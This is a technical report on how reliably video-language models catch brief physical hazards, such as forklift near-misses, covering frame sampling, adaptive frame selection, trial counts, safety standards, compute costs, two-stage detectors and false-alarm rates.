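| A | 12.2–12.8 s | none | – | no danger | – | never sampled |
| B | 12.7–13.3 s | 13.0 s | no | no danger | reports the person | lost in token reduction |
| C | 12.7–13.3 s | 13.0 s | yes | no danger | reports the person | lost in token reduction |
| D | 12.7–13.3 s | 13.0 s | yes | no danger | no danger | present but not used |
| E | 12.7–13.3 s | 13.0 s | yes | correct, at 17.5 s | – | noticed too late |

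Trial C shows why human judgement isn't enough. Reviewers could see the person in the resized frame, but the rerun with more tokens suggests that pooling or pruning had removed something the model needed. The tester should repeat both runs a few times, because the model's answers sometimes change by chance.

In trial D, the model may be unable to recognise this kind of danger at all. Showing it a close-up of the event alone would test that. If the task were to tell whether the worker and forklift were getting closer, one frame would not be enough, and trials B to E would all count as never sampled.

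Over many trials, these labels show how much a repair could gain. Suppose 60% of events appear in a sampled frame, 90% of those survive token reduction, the model reports 70% of the survivors, and 80% of its reports come in time. The agent catches

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 30%

of events. Sampling fast enough to catch all of them would raise this to about 50%, if the other rates stayed the same. The time limit has to include the model's real processing time, which the timing measures of PaSBench-Video leave out.

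### Plot detection against duration and size

A single detection rate depends on how many long, easy events the tester included. Plotting the detection rate against event duration avoids this problem. The most useful point on the curve is the shortest duration at which the agent catches 95% of events.

Sampling sets a floor for that figure. With uniform sampling at 1 FPS and a task that takes one frame, even a perfect model doesn't reach 95% until events last 0.95 seconds. If the task takes two frames, the floor is 1.95 seconds. If an agent reaches 95% only at three seconds, the steps after sampling account for the gap between the floor and three seconds. Some curves level off below 95%, in which case the tester should report that the agent didn't reach the target at any duration tested.

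The same kind of curve gives the smallest object the agent reliably catches, but size and duration also have to be tested together. An agent may catch 95% of one-second events when the person is 400 pixels tall, and 95% of 50-pixel people when they stay for ten seconds, yet it could still miss most 50-pixel people who appear for one second. The tester therefore has to report a grid showing the detection rate for each combination of size and duration.

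### How many trials are enough?

If an agent misses a share p of events, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Three hundred trials without a miss therefore support a claim that the agent misses less than 1% of such events. Ten out of ten only shows that it catches at least 74%. A few misses are acceptable if the test is larger:

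| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| catches at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| catches at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too optimistic.

A grid of six durations and five sizes with 59 trials each takes 1,770 runs. One can measure much of the sampling loss with less compute by running the sampler without the model on thousands of start times. One can then use the model runs mainly for events that reached the input.

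The trials also have to be independent. Testing with 300 time-shifted copies of one staged near-miss reveals a lot about the sampler but little about whether the model would recognise a different near-miss. Published benchmarks have a similar weakness. By Song and colleagues' measure of diversity, a draw of 200 questions typically had only as much variety as 32 distinct ones. If a test had only 32 independent trials, a perfect result would not rule out a miss rate of about 9%, though the diversity measure is not a count of independent trials.

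For false alarms, hours of footage matter more than the number of clips. If false alarms occur independently and an agent raises none in T hours of clean footage, its false alarm rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per eight-hour shift therefore takes 24 hours of clean footage without a false alarm.

### Where inserted events mislead

An inserted event can be unrealistically easy to notice. *NeMo* (2025) criticises earlier tests for inserting images, such as pictures of fruit, that look nothing like the surrounding video. It instead uses clips from the same source, with similar settings and camera work. *VideoChat-Flash* (2025) adds that the inserted images and questions may resemble the model's training data.

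Inserted images look artificial, which most helps systems that choose frames by content, because their attention mechanism or change detector picks up the sudden cut. The content-based method of Zhao and colleagues beat uniform sampling by 72 percentage points on inserted images. On real footage of crime and violence, at one frame every ten seconds, it captured 63.8% of events, compared with 60.6% for uniform sampling. The real events lasted longer, which helps uniform sampling, but both methods still missed more than a third of them. A test on inserted images alone would greatly overstate the benefit of choosing frames by content for that footage.

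Filming staged events on site reduces the problem, although a performer may make a near-miss more obvious than a real one. Any bound from the test applies only to the kinds of events the test included.

In everyday use, there is no list of true events to check the model's answers against. Cao and colleagues propose a partial check for questions about order. The system asks the model which event came first, once with the frames forwards and once with them reversed. If the frames show the order, the answer should flip. If it doesn't, the system samples again or declines to answer. Under this rule, the five models that could read order answered 47 to 85% of the questions and got 92 to 100% of those right. The check wouldn't work for an open question such as "did anything dangerous happen?", because it has no reversed answer.

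### What safety standards require

Standards for older camera systems already set coverage requirements. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2017), which ISO reviewed and kept in force in 2023, applies to cameras that detect drowning. The supplier must map the areas the system covers and those it doesn't, and test the system in the pool where it is installed. The alarm must sound within 15 seconds of a body coming to rest on the bottom, the detection rate must be at least 80%, and false alarms may average at most five per day for each pool.

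A body that lies still for 15 seconds would appear in many frames even at 1 FPS, so blind spots are a bigger concern than sampling. The standard treats the cameras as an aid to lifeguards because a compliant system may miss one case in five. ISO is drafting another standard for detecting involuntary submersion from the moment it begins, which leaves less time to detect it.

Machine guarding is closer to the forklift problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) adopts an international specification for cameras that stop a machine when something blocks their view of a patterned background. The supplier must state the smallest object the device detects, up to 200 millimetres. The device must detect an object of that size anywhere in its zone, whether the object is still or moving at up to 1.6 metres per second. It must do so within a stated response time that allows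 for the worst-case frame rate. At that speed, a point crosses a half-metre zone in 0.31 seconds, and sampling at 1 FPS would miss it 69% of the time.

Testers use cylinders to represent fingers and hands, cones for arms and legs, and a sphere for the body. They must consider black, white and reflective surfaces, and leave a test piece for 96 hours in the position with the least contrast. A companion specification for stereo cameras from the international electrical standards body (IEC, 2022) includes a chart of detection probability against the test piece's position.

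These rules cover simpler tasks than judging whether a scene is dangerous. The pool standard defines detection as recognising a stationary mass on the bottom, and the machinery specification excludes complex classification of objects. No published standard appears to set a minimum event coverage for video-language models. The pool standard makes the coverage map part of the supplier's contract, and a buyer of a video-language model can do the same. For a warehouse monitor, the contract could state the shortest and smallest near-miss the system must detect, where in the frame and how quickly it must do so, and how many false alarms are allowed per shift.

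## Does choosing frames adaptively catch more than spacing them evenly?

A monitor needs 6,000 evenly spaced frames per hour to guarantee one frame of every 0.6-second near-miss, and nearly all of those frames will show nothing dangerous. Adaptive methods are meant to take fewer frames from uneventful stretches and more from the moments that matter. They raise scores on long-video tests, but the evidence on brief events is mixed, and hazards that nobody asked about are the hardest case for most of these methods.

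### Scoring frames against the question

A frame selector picks frames by their content or by the user's question. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*, propose one called AKS. It takes candidate frames at 1 FPS, and a small image-text model scores how well each candidate matches the question. AKS then looks for the M frames with the highest value of

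total relevance + λ · coverage

Coverage measures how evenly the chosen frames are spread over the video. AKS splits the video in half and applies a penalty equal to the difference in the number of chosen frames between the halves. It then repeats this within each half, and so on. The weight λ sets how much coverage counts.

Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so AKS approximates it. It compares the average score of the top M candidate frames with the average score of all candidates. If the gap is large, a few frames clearly stand out, and AKS takes the top M. If the gap is small, it splits the video in half, allocates M/2 frames to each half and repeats the comparison within each.

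If the question is "When did the truck arrive?", the scores may peak so sharply that AKS takes every frame from the same half-minute. If the question is "What happened during this shift?", probably no frame stands out, so AKS keeps splitting the video and selects frames spread across all of it.

With 64 frames, AKS raised LLaVA-Video's accuracy from 58.9% to 62.7% on LongVideoBench and from 64.4% to 65.3% on Video-MME. Covering the whole video mattered on Video-MME, where many questions depend on several moments. Taking only the top-scoring frames gave 63.7% there, below the 64.4% from even spacing.

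However, these tests contain few brief events. When Tang and colleagues reduced the candidates to one every ten seconds, AKS still scored 60.1% on LongVideoBench, better than even spacing. Candidates that far apart would usually miss a 0.6-second event. Even at the normal 1 FPS, such an event has a 40% chance of falling between two candidates, where AKS can't select it.

### Looking, reasoning and looking again

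Small matching models also struggle with complicated questions. *A.I.R* (Zou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video in which the presenter makes tofu and then introduces a Buddhist temple. When the question was what the presenter introduced after the tofu, the matching model gave the temple frame a score of only 0.4, compared with 0.7 for a tofu frame and 0.8 for a market frame.

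Their method, A.I.R., adds a video-language model that examines a few frames at a time:

1. A matching model scores frames at 1 FPS. A.I.R. keeps stretches of video with high scores, merges those less than two seconds apart, and drops any shorter than three seconds. It takes the best frames from each remaining stretch.
2. It ranks the intervals between these frames by their average score, how much the score varies, and their length.
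3. The video-language model examines 12 frames from the top-ranked intervals and rates each from 1 to 5. A.I.R. keeps those rated 4 or 5.
4. If it still needs more frames, it takes new ones from the full-rate video around the frames it kept, and returns to the ranking step. It stops after six rounds at most.

With at most 32 frames, A.I.R. raised InternVL-3's accuracy from 58.3% to 62.8% on LongVideoBench and from 65.6% to 68.2% on Video-MME. Its repeated analysis took about 42 seconds per question, while the model answered in less than one second with evenly spaced frames.

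With its default settings, A.I.R. can miss brief events because it samples at 1 FPS and drops any high-scoring stretch shorter than three seconds. A 0.6-second near-miss produces at most one high-scoring frame, so A.I.R. drops it, though a later search around a neighbouring frame may find it again.

But that search isn't very fine either. If A.I.R. has kept one frame of the near-miss, the paper's formula puts the closest new frame at least 15 frames away, or 0.6 seconds in 24 FPS video, which is already outside the event. The paper's text instead gives the minimum as 10 frames, or 0.4 seconds, which could still fall inside it. An operator could change these settings, but only after deciding that such short events matter.

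### Following the motion data in compressed video

Video files already record what changes from frame to frame. *RESUME* (2026) explains that an I-frame is a complete image, while the frames that follow it store motion vectors and residuals. Motion vectors record where blocks of the existing picture have moved, and residuals record whatever that motion can't explain. *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) points out that residuals can mark things that have just come into view. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf, nothing in the previous frame predicts the worker's appearance, so the residual is large. Software can detect this without a user's question.

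*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) uses this data to decide where tokens go. It adds up the bytes needed to store the predicted frames and closes a group of frames whenever the total reaches a quota. Groups are therefore shorter in busy periods than in quiet ones, and they have a maximum length. Each group contributes one complete image.

The remaining tokens go to the 32-by-32-pixel blocks with the most motion and the largest residuals. A penalty for taking many blocks from the same frame prevents any one frame from using up all these tokens. The software packs the chosen blocks into composite images and records where and when each block appeared.

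The paper compares choosing frames adaptively with spacing them evenly on the same model. In its own test, JumpScore, the model has to list the time of every jump in 189 videos of people skipping rope, where jumps come about 0.4 seconds apart. In Charades-STA, the model has to identify when a described action takes place.

| Frame budget | JumpScore, even spacing | JumpScore, motion data | Charades-STA, even spacing | Charades-STA, motion data |
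|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.5 | 39.4 | 17.4 | 42.4 |
| 16 | 36.7 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 51.0 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 58.3 | 53.1 | 49.9 |
| 64 | 39.9 | 71.3 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| 128 | 45.4 | 74.9 | – | – |

The JumpScore result is the best evidence here that adaptive selection can recover brief events. Most of the videos last 30 to 90 seconds, so 64 evenly spaced frames are at least half a second apart and miss many jumps. On ordinary questions about long videos, the average gains from adaptive selection were much smaller, at 1.2 to 2.6 points.

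This method easily handles a video of someone skipping rope, because the person jumping causes most of the change in the picture. In a warehouse, other moving forklifts and flickering lights also change the picture, so the method has to divide its tokens between them and the near-miss. In video from a moving car, almost the whole picture changes all the time, and a pedestrian on a collision course may produce less motion than the trees beside the road.

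*LLaVA-OneVision-2* also did worse at predicting future events and estimating the paths of moving objects with motion data than with evenly spaced frames. A collision warning needs both abilities. The paper recommends ordinary frames when the decisive detail is small or static, which would include a distant pedestrian or a person lying still on the floor.

Some methods that use motion data can't recover a skipped event. *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* uses the data only to choose which tokens to keep from frames that the software has already sampled. *CoPE-VideoLM* (2026) and *RESUME* instead convert the motion vectors and residuals into a few tokens. *RESUME* estimates that a million tokens could then cover about 6 to 15 hours of video at 1 FPS, compared with 1.4 hours if the model encodes every frame in full. Frequent sampling therefore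 requires fewer tokens, but eight tokens per frame can't hold much detail about a small object.

### Letting the model choose what to watch

In September 2026, Google released an "agentic" mode for several Gemini Flash models. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) explains that the model calls an internal tool to load parts of a video while it works on an answer. The model chooses the segment, the frame rate and whether to load images, sound or a transcript. It can then resample a few seconds that look interesting at a higher rate.

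Google advertises up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. These figures come from different tests, as PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* (2026) shows with the numbers from Google's charts for Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Test | Tokens per question, static | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (complex reasoning) | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |
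| 1H-VideoQA (long videos) | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The 88% saving applies to the two tests with long videos. The 7% is the relative gain on Minerva, equal to 5.3 percentage points. Static mode sampled at 1 FPS in all three tests.

The token savings come from processing less of the video. At 70 tokens per frame, 47,700 tokens would cover at most about 680 frames, or one every five seconds over an hour. The model can concentrate those frames where the answer is likely to be, but that leaves even fewer for the rest of the video. Concentrating them works well if the question or the transcript indicates where to look. Silent footage from a warehouse camera has no transcript, and a 0.6-second near-miss may leave no hint in the frames around it.

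Google recommends starting with agentic mode for long videos and questions about specific moments. It recommends static mode for quick answers about clips shorter than five minutes and for tasks that need frame-level precision across the entire clip. Searching a whole recording for near-misses is the second kind of task, but static mode's default of 1 FPS isn't precise enough for it, so the developer would also have to raise the frame rate.

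Doshi and Lučić list anomaly detection and finding split-second changes among the uses of agentic mode. None of the three published tests measures how often the mode finds a brief hazard.

### When the events are brief

Liu and colleagues tested adapted versions of AKS and A.I.R. on Moment-Video, their benchmark of brief events. Each method chose 64 frames per video. The second column gives the number of the 609 timed events those frames covered, and the last three give each model's accuracy on all 1,000 questions.

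| Method | Events covered | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3.5-30B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 582 | 21.4% | 10.4% | 24.0% |
| AKS | 567 | 21.2% | 10.3% | 24.9% |
| A.I.R. | 559–562 | 20.5% | 9.7% | 25.0% |

Both selectors covered fewer events than even spacing. AKS took more frames of some events but missed others entirely. Accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, and whether it rose or fell depended on the model.

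This test leaves selectors little room to improve on even spacing. Half of the videos last about eight seconds or less, so 64 evenly spaced frames are at most an eighth of a second apart, and a typical event of 0.54 seconds appears in at least four of them. Even spacing missed only 27 events in total. In an hour-long video, 64 evenly spaced frames would be 56 seconds apart, and the same event would have a 1% chance of appearing in one. A selector with any useful clue could do much better. The result shows that selectors can discard events that even spacing would have caught, but it doesn't show that even spacing is better for long recordings.

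A selector can score higher without finding more events, because removing irrelevant frames can by itself raise a model's accuracy, as LSDBench showed.

### The hazard nobody asked about

AKS and A.I.R. choose frames that match the user's question, and Gemini's agentic mode searches for an answer to it. But a hazard is often something the user didn't think to ask about.

Suppose someone asks how many pallets a truck delivered in a two-minute clip. A selector has 64 frames and puts 48 into the 20 seconds of unloading. The other 16 cover the remaining 100 seconds, 6.25 seconds apart. If a 0.6-second near-miss happens elsewhere in the warehouse during those 100 seconds, it has a 10% chance of appearing in a frame, compared with 32% under even spacing. If it happens during the unloading, it is certain to appear. Averaged over all possible moments, its chance falls from 32% to 25%, because the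 extra frames of the unloading mostly repeat what nearby frames show.

Selectors often do worse than even spacing when a question has little connection to the video's content, according to *KFS-Bench* (2025). The frames' scores then vary for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as whether a frame happens to resemble a word in the question. A vague question like "Did anything unusual happen?" probably has this problem, since no particular image looks like "anything unusual".

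Some newer selectors are designed to detect such cases. The method in *KFS-Bench* estimates how closely the question relates to the video and uses this to balance relevance against scene variety. *AdaRD-key* (2025) also rewards frames that look different from one another, and has a safeguard for questions that match the video weakly. Variety helps if the near-miss looks unlike the rest of the shift. But a worker two metres from a forklift looks much like a worker five metres from one, so a selector that rewards variety may treat the dangerous frame as a duplicate.

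### Asking about danger all the time

An operator can give the selector a fixed safety query that applies whatever the user asks. *Metadata-Aware Multi-Prompt Reasoning for Zero-Shot Accident Understanding* (2026) does this for surveillance video of traffic accidents. It samples at 8 FPS, scores every frame against the words "traffic accident", and selects the highest-scoring frames. The search window runs from two seconds before the earliest selected frame to two seconds after the latest.

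The method takes the middle of that window as the time of the accident, so a single false match can shift the estimate by many seconds. If most of the best frames come from a crash at second 50 but one comes from second 10, the window runs from second 8 to second 52, and the estimated time is second 30.

It also assumes that the video contains an accident and that the accident looks like one. Frames of wrecked cars match the phrase "traffic accident" well, but a near-miss leaves no wreck, and the frames just before a collision may look like ordinary traffic.

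More specific questions can help, such as "a person close to a moving forklift" or "a person lying on the floor". If the matching model converts images and text separately, as this one does, it has to process each frame only once. Each extra question then adds one short text to process and a simple comparison per frame, so checking for many hazards takes little more compute than checking for one. However, the list still won't include hazards that nobody anticipated.

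Some systems use descriptions instead of scores. *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (2025) divides a video into short segments and has a model describe the last frame of each one. A language model then reads the descriptions and picks out the incident. This can reveal a danger that wasn't on any list, but an incident that begins and ends between two described frames won't appear in the descriptions.

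A standing safety question is better suited to choosing frames than to raising alarms. In PaSBench-Video, Zhao and colleagues instructed models to warn only of a concrete, visible risk, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave false warnings in most of the safe videos. If the same question only decides which seconds deserve more frames, a false match wastes some tokens but doesn't disturb anyone, so the operator can set a much lower threshold for a match.

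### Choosing by change, and a direct test on accidents

Selecting frames by change or surprise doesn't require a list of hazards. Motion data can reveal a sudden movement between two sampled frames, which a question-based selector running at 1 FPS can't detect. But change doesn't necessarily indicate danger. In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, a method that responds to visual change far outperformed even spacing on artificially inserted images but led by only about three points on real footage of crime and violence.

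*dKFD* (2026) reports the most direct test of a frame selector on hazards. The selector divides its frames among the periods before, during and after an event, because a question about the cause of a crash needs different frames from a question about the damage. The test used 6,000 questions about road accidents, and the reported results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B used 12 frames per video.

The selector did better overall than one that took the highest-scoring frames, which tended to cluster around the impact. Compared with even spacing, it did slightly better with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, about the same with LLaVA-OneVision and worse with InternVL3-2B. These are small models, and the test should be easier than real monitoring because the questions state that an accident took place, which a monitor would have to detect. Even so, the selector had no consistent advantage over even spacing.

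### An even minimum beneath the adaptive part

A system can also reserve some frames for even spacing and let a selector place the rest. If the reserved frames are s seconds apart, an event lasting d seconds has at least a min(1, d/s) chance of appearing in one of them, regardless of what the user asked or which frames the selector chooses.

This protection is weak when the frame budget is small. If the system reserves 32 of its 64 frames for even spacing across the two-minute clip, those frames are 3.75 seconds apart, and the near-miss has at least a 16% chance of being sampled. Spacing all 64 frames evenly would give it a 32% chance.

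Combining even spacing with adaptive selection makes more sense with a million-token budget. Sampling one frame every 0.6 seconds produces 6,000 frames per hour of video, which takes 420,000 tokens at 70 tokens per frame. This guarantees one frame of every 0.6-second near-miss. Guaranteeing three frames by even spacing alone would require 5 FPS and 1.26 million tokens, which exceeds the budget.

With the remaining 580,000 tokens, the system could resample about 100 suspicious moments, each for two seconds at 10 FPS and 280 tokens per frame. Even sampling would ensure that every near-miss leaves some evidence, and adaptive resampling would add the frames needed to tell whether the worker and the forklift were getting closer. The system is weakest when choosing what to resample, because it has to find the single low-resolution frame that looks suspicious enough. Zooming in on part of a frame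 depends on a similar first clue.

*LLaVA-OneVision-2* has a built-in minimum of this kind because every group contributes one complete image and no group can exceed a maximum length. AKS has no fixed minimum, so it can take all its frames from one short period if their scores stand out enough. A developer who uses Gemini can make two requests, one in static mode at a chosen frame rate and one in agentic mode with a safety question.

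### Stored video can wait, but a live scene can't

All four approaches mainly suit stored video. AKS and A.I.R. compare scores from the whole recording before they choose frames. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* calculates its quota from the size of the whole file and leaves live video to future work. Google offers agentic mode for uploaded files and YouTube videos. A 42-second search is fine for someone reviewing yesterday's footage, who can ask another question if the first finds nothing.

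A live monitor can keep recent frames in a buffer and search them, but the accident may already have happened by the time the model notices something and looks again. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) reports that in 490 dashcam clips, the median time from the first sign of danger to the accident was 1.7 seconds, and 92% of the accidents happened within three seconds.

Suppose a monitor samples at 1 FPS and the model takes one second to answer. On average, the next frame arrives half a second after the danger appears, and the first answer comes a second later. That leaves 0.2 seconds before the median accident. Checking the buffer again would take another second and finish 0.8 seconds after the impact.

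*Same Clip, Different Moment* avoids a second look by giving the model dense frames from the start. Each decision uses 31 frames spaced evenly over the previous five seconds, one every sixth of a second. The next decision comes half a second later and shares 28 of those frames, so a system that stores its processed frames would need to encode only three new ones.

Live systems can also use standing questions, which save the user from asking repeatedly. *StreamingClaw Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that turns a user's request into continuous monitoring and sends an alert when a stated condition occurs, for example a specific risk. The agent still depends on the frames it receives.

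Few experiments have tested adaptive sampling for live hazards. The closest is the test of HD-Guard, the two-stage system for household robots, in which faster sampling after a first flag produced only slightly more timely warnings.

A late second look at the footage can still be useful if nobody has to react immediately. For example, a monitor that logs near-misses can search its buffer ten seconds later and record whether a forklift braked or a worker jumped clear. This works only if something in the first pass triggers the search before the buffer overwrites those frames.

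## What does closer watching cost, and when is it worth paying?

A monitor can watch more closely by sampling more frames, keeping more detail in each one, or having the model make decisions more often. All three require more computation, and more frequent decisions also tend to produce more false alarms.

PaSBench-Video, the accident-warning benchmark, shows how slow closer watching can be. It calls for a decision on a new three-second window every 0.3 seconds, but in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that even the fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds per window. About one answer in 20 took at least two to five times the median, depending on the model. Two small open models running on one of the researchers' own graphics processors needed more than 100 seconds per window.

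An operator could keep up with the 0.3-second step by running a dozen copies of the fastest model in parallel, but each answer would still come 3.5 seconds late. Each copy would also have to work from an older summary, because the model's summary of one window wouldn't be ready in time for the next.

The researchers estimated that watching one camera for a day would cost from $49 with an open-weight model to about $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7. This assumes 28,800 windows a day, or one every three seconds. The 0.3-second step used in the benchmark would produce 288,000 windows and raise the cost to between $490 and about $120,000. One window every three seconds still covers the whole recording, but a danger that appears just after one window ends won't be checked until the next, almost three seconds later.

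### What falling prices have changed

Prices have dropped since May. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, and Anthropic says typical workloads cost about 40% less because the model also uses fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs a fortieth as much per token as Opus 5.5.

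The number of tokens per window matters just as much. The $12,000 estimate is 42 cents per window, which would pay for about 100,000 input tokens at Opus 5.5's price. A leaner monitor could use 5,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per window. That input is enough for 31 frames at 150 tokens each and a short prompt. The table uses the September prices listed in a blog post by Willison (2026).

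| Model | Cost per window | One window every 3 s, per day | One window every 0.3 s, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.06 cents | $17 | $173 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.2 cents | $346 | $3,456 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.4 cents | $691 | $6,912 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 cents | $1,728 | $17,280 |

A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for all four models.

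AI prices will probably keep falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. At that rate, price declines would offset the tenfold cost of shortening the step from three seconds to 0.3 in about 11 months. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so video monitoring may follow a different trend. Getting the same performance at a lower price also doesn't improve poor warnings.

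### A cheap detector in front of a large model

A two-stage system uses less compute by running a small detector on every frame and calling the large model only when the detector finds something suspicious. The idea is older than language models, and *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) traces it to Viola and Jones's face detector, which rejects most parts of an image after a few quick checks.

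The average cost of a window is

cost = scan + trigger rate × full analysis

and the share of hazards that the system catches is

share caught = share the detector passes on × share of those the large model recognises

The large model never receives a hazard that the detector rejects, so the detector's share is a ceiling for the whole system.

Suppose a warehouse monitor handles 28,800 windows a day. The detector's scan costs 0.01 cents per window, and the large model's full analysis costs 2.4 cents. The large model recognises 80% of the hazards it receives. At a strict setting, the detector passes on 5% of all windows, including 90% of the hazards. At a looser setting, it passes on 20% of all windows, including 98% of the hazards.

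| Setup | Computing cost per day | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strict detector, then large model | $37 | 72% |
| Loose detector, then large model | $141 | 78% |
| Large model on every window | $691 | 80% |

The strict setting cuts the cost by about 95% and lowers the detection rate by eight percentage points. A perfect large model would raise that rate only from 72% to 90%.

The detector can also reduce sampling losses. If it runs at 30 FPS, a 0.6-second near-miss appears in 18 of the frames it checks. If the detector flags the event, the system can send the large model several of those frames from a buffer.

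Some systems save even more power by keeping the camera itself off. *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* (2026) describes sleepyCAM, in which a low-power trigger wakes a small computer and its camera. This suits battery-powered monitors, but a brief event may be over before the camera starts recording.

### How well do two-stage systems work?

*Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage system for surveillance video. Before monitoring starts, a model watches ordinary footage and writes rules for what is normal in that place. During monitoring, the system discards frames without motion and uses a small image-text model to compare the rest with the rules. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then describes the suspicious frames, and another model checks these descriptions against the rules.

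When 1% of the frames were abnormal, Cerberus processed an average of 57.7 frames per second, about 150 times as many as the most accurate competing system, and its accuracy score was 97% of that system's. But much of the speed advantage came from the competitor being slow. In a test of Cerberus's own components, analysing every frame took 14.6 hours, while the two-stage version took 0.69 hours, about 21 times faster.

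Even the 21-fold gain may not carry over to real footage, because the researchers reached the 1% level by duplicating normal frames. The duplicates added very little work for the large model, perhaps because repeated frames show no motion. Judging by the published times, roughly a third of the normal frames in the original test set reached the large model. If the duplicates had passed at the same rate, the two-stage version would have needed almost six hours.

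Cerberus also missed many abnormal frames. Its detector was set to forward at least 95% of them, but the full system flagged only 48% on one dataset and 41% on another. The large model and the final check therefore rejected about half or more of the abnormal frames they received. An event usually spans many frames, so the system may still have detected more than half of the events.

*DAT* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on 1,520 traffic-camera videos of accidents. A small object detector called a large model on 13.7% of the frames. The system located 64.9% of the accidents to within two seconds. A competing system caught slightly more but made about six times as many calls.

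DAT did much worse on continuous video than on still images, where it had detected 96.4% of accidents. Its first alert took 3.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds when a cloud model analysed every frame. Three seconds is soon enough to call an ambulance, but too late to prevent most collisions. On videos of industrial machines, DAT caught 35.6% of anomalies, about three times as many as the best competitor, but only 12% of the events it flagged were real anomalies.

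Sending video to a remote model also takes network capacity. DAT analyses video near the camera and sends a short text alert before any pictures. On a congested connection, its average alarm delay, weighted by urgency, was 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds for one competing method.

Calling the large model less often doesn't always make a system proportionally faster. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* found that, on its small computer, moving image data took longer than running the detector. When this happens, the saving in computation and the gain in speed can differ tenfold.

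A robot or car can't always wait for the large model, so its small detector must be allowed to trigger the brakes without confirmation. The large model can then assess whether it should continue.

### Cameras that report changes instead of frames

Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal when its brightness changes by more than a set proportion, so the camera has no fixed frame times. The signal gives the pixel's position, the time to within about a microsecond, and whether the pixel became brighter or darker. A still scene produces almost no data, while a worker stepping in front of a forklift immediately produces a burst of signals.

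Event cameras use little power and cope well with extreme lighting. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* lists a power use of 10 to 100 milliwatts and a brightness range of at least 120 decibels, or a million to one, compared with about a thousand to one for ordinary cameras. But event cameras don't measure absolute brightness and respond poorly to slow changes, so a person lying still on the floor may produce no signal.

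*Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) combines an event camera with an ordinary camera running at 20 FPS. One neural network processes each full image, and another uses that image's features to update the detected objects as the event camera records brightness changes. Together, the cameras register changes within 0.2 milliseconds, as fast as a 5,000 FPS camera, but produce only about as much data as a 45 FPS camera.

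The researchers tested how well the system located road users during the 50 milliseconds between images. Without the event camera, the detection score fell by 10.8 points out of 100 when the system treated objects as stationary, and by 6.4 when it projected their motion forward in a straight line. With the event camera, the score stayed almost level. The test left out objects that appeared or disappeared between images, so its scores don't measure how well the system detects a pedestrian who suddenly steps out, although the paper does show examples of cars detected as they enter the view.

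The method needed thousands of times less computation than comparable ones but ran only 3.7 times faster, because ordinary processors can't fully exploit such sparse data. Newer hardware may help. The Robotics and Perception Group's *Autonomous Driving* page lists a 2026 chip design, ETHEREAL, that needs 25.6 microseconds per calculation.

An event camera removes the 33-millisecond gap between frames at 30 FPS, which saves a car with a fast detector up to half a metre at 50 km/h. That gain is negligible if a language model then takes a second to answer, during which the car travels 14 metres. With a slow model, an event camera is more useful as an always-on trigger. *EPCNet* similarly pairs an event camera with a conventional one as an "artificial fovea" for more efficient monitoring, and *EventDrive* (2026) brings event cameras to vision-language models for driving. In a busy warehouse,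 an event camera would also react to every harmless movement, so another system would still have to judge which changes are dangerous.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose one window in 10,000 contains a hazard, and the model wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms per 10,000 windows, so even if it caught every hazard, only about one alarm in 101 would be real. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% to bring false alarms down to about one per hazard.

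A 1% error rate is realistic, or even optimistic, for the models in PaSBench-Video. On safe surveillance clips averaging 83 seconds, GPT-5.4 mini gave the fewest warnings of the models with published counts, with an average of 2.8 per clip, or about 1% of its decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88, or about 32%. Merging repeated warnings reduces the number of interruptions, but GPT-5.4 mini still gave at least one warning in 44% of the clips. Over a day of similar footage, that would be about 460 separate interruptions.

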